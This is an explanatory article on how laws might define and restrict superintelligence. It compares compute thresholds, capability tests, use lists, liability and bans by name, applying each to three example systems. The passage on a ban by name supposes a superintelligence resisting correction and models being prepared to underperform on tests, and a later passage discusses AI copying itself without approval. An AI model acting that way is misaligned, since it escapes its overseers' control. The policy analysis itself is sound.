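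Trump also wants companies to adopt the term, and on 28 November he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis. *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that the government can set the vocabulary its staff use at work but can't force companies to repeat the president's opinion of a technology. Walker's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* (2026) reports that Trump had been complaining about the Fox News host Shannon Bream, who kept saying "AI" on air the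 next day.

The order's current definition may be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the abilities of advanced systems, along with any changes to existing laws that mention AI. No proposal appears to have been public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the definition borrowed from the older statute. The order only requires Kratsios to send the proposal to the president, so he may have met the deadline without publishing anything.

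Mondaq warns that agencies have built contract terms, grant conditions and reporting duties on the existing definition of AI. A new definition in that proposal could change who has to comply with them, and companies could face different definitions in federal and state law. The proposal might also try to override state AI laws.

If Congress adopted the order's definition and then banned "super intelligence", the ban would cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the term for a frontier language model that is close to, or has reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". That is nearer to Bostrom's meaning, but Congress would also have to define "close to".

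### Three systems under five rules

The five approaches differ most clearly when applied to the same three systems. The first is a spam filter with 10 million parameters, trained on a billion words of email. The second is GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading general model in November 2026. The third is ESM3, a protein design model that EvolutionaryScale trained with about 10²⁴ operations and released in 2024.

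The table assumes that every developer must follow each rule, although the Future of Life Institute's statement has no legal force and OpenAI's framework covers only OpenAI's models.

| Rule | Spam filter | GPT-6.2 Astra | ESM3 | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by name (Future of Life Institute) | No | No, but work on its successors might count as development | No | Nobody, until there is an agreed list of tasks and a pass mark |
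| Computing power (AI Act, 10²⁵ operations) | No | Almost certainly | No | A regulator with the developer's training and hardware records |
| Tested capability (OpenAI's levels) | No | Yes, judging by an earlier version | Uncertain | Testers with full access to the model and expertise in biology and cybersecurity |
| Use (AI Act's high-risk list) | Not for sorting mail | Depends on the customer | Not if its sole purpose is scientific research | Inspectors who visit customers |
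| Harm (Product Liability Directive) | If a defect destroys someone's personal files, for example | If a defect causes injury or other listed damage | The same, but the link to the tool may be hard to prove | Courts, after the harm |

All three systems count as Super Intelligence under the US order, and none of them does under the Future of Life Institute's definition.

The spam filter took about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations to train, less than a hundred-millionth of the AI Act's threshold. Only the liability rule is likely to affect it, which seems appropriate for a product whose failures are common, small and easy to fix.

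OpenAI has not published how much computation went into Astra, but leading models probably passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023. An earlier version of Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity in September 2026. Astra is still not a superintelligence, since neither it nor its main competitor met Epoch AI's standard for doing an employee's work.

ESM3 is the hardest case. It falls below the EU's computing threshold, it isn't a general-purpose model, and research tools are exempt from the list of uses. OpenAI's High level for biology covers models that help novices, and a novice might get little from a program that designs proteins. The Critical level covers models that could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. That criterion suits this kind of tool better, but it takes specialists to apply. Biden's lower threshold for biological models would have covered ESM3, which exceeds it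 by a factor of about ten. A rule aimed at general intelligence, whether it measures computing power or names superintelligence, will tend to miss a narrow tool that is dangerous in one field.

### The argument for a ban by name

Supporters of a ban argue that it has to take effect before the system exists, because if a superintelligence could resist correction, a law that applied only after tests had confirmed its abilities would come too late. They can add that a law naming superintelligence itself applies however a company builds it, while every substitute leaves a loophole. Developers can train more efficiently to get under a computing limit, or prepare a model to do badly on a test.

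The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a precedent in international law. Rather than listing banned germs, it bans biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so it also covers weapons that nobody had invented when states signed it.

Critics reply that nobody could tell when a company had broken the ban. Suppose an AI significantly beats all humans at 930 of 1,000 tasks. It counts as a superintelligence if "essentially all" tasks means 90% of them, but not if it means 95%. The developer also might not find out that it had broken the ban until after training, because running the same training program for a few more weeks could turn a legal model into an illegal one.

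Some descriptions of superintelligence would be even harder to enforce. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that people could not control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A regulator could not use this as a legal limit without a scale for measuring "1000x smarter".

A vague law can still be useful. Drivers know roughly what "reckless" means because courts have applied the word to thousands of cases. But courts would have no earlier cases of superintelligence to learn from, and supporters of the ban fear that the first clear breach would be irreversible. Supporters can answer that the ban is on development, so a prosecutor could rely on a company's stated aims. Several companies say they want to build superintelligence, but they could stop saying so and continue the same work.

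The Biological Weapons Convention has this problem too. Its broad ban set a standard that most states accepted, but the convention has no inspectors to catch violations. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

### Measurable stand-ins

Some supporters of a ban have therefore looked for something measurable to prohibit instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have governments monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would need about five years to reach the cap. That is slow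 enough that inspectors could concentrate on larger groups.

Inspectors could check such a limit, but it is a poor proxy for superintelligence. It is ten times lower than the EU's threshold and would forbid models like those that hundreds of millions of people already use. ESM3, which nobody considers a superintelligence, is almost exactly at the limit. The limit would also weaken as training became more efficient, so the researchers would restrict work on better methods too. That work needs far fewer chips than a large training run, so inspectors would find it much harder to detect.

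Behaviour is another possible stand-in. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines, including one that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". An inspector could apply this to Agent K by checking whether it can start a copy that nobody has approved, and the maker could comply by removing that permission. The rule covers a weak system that copies itself but not a very capable one that does not, which makes sense if loss of control is the main worry.

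The FRONTIER Act's audits would examine recursive self-improvement, the process that might lead to superintelligence. A law could, for example, require an outside audit once AI leads half of a company's research. But Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research relied on ratings by the company's own models, and auditors would need access to internal records to produce their own figure. The SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast capabilities grow would need an agreed index, and a limit of 10% a year would mean little if the index's designers could change its scale.

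A legislator who wants to prevent superintelligence can name it in the law's statement of purpose and put measurable limits in the articles that inspectors enforce. Each limit needs a named body that can lower it when a system below it turns out to be dangerous, and raise it when systems above it prove harmless. Computing power is a sensible first filter because companies know how much they will use before training starts. Regulators can then use capability tests to decide which models need stronger safeguards. Specialised biological tools should have their own threshold, since a limit designed for general models would probably miss them.
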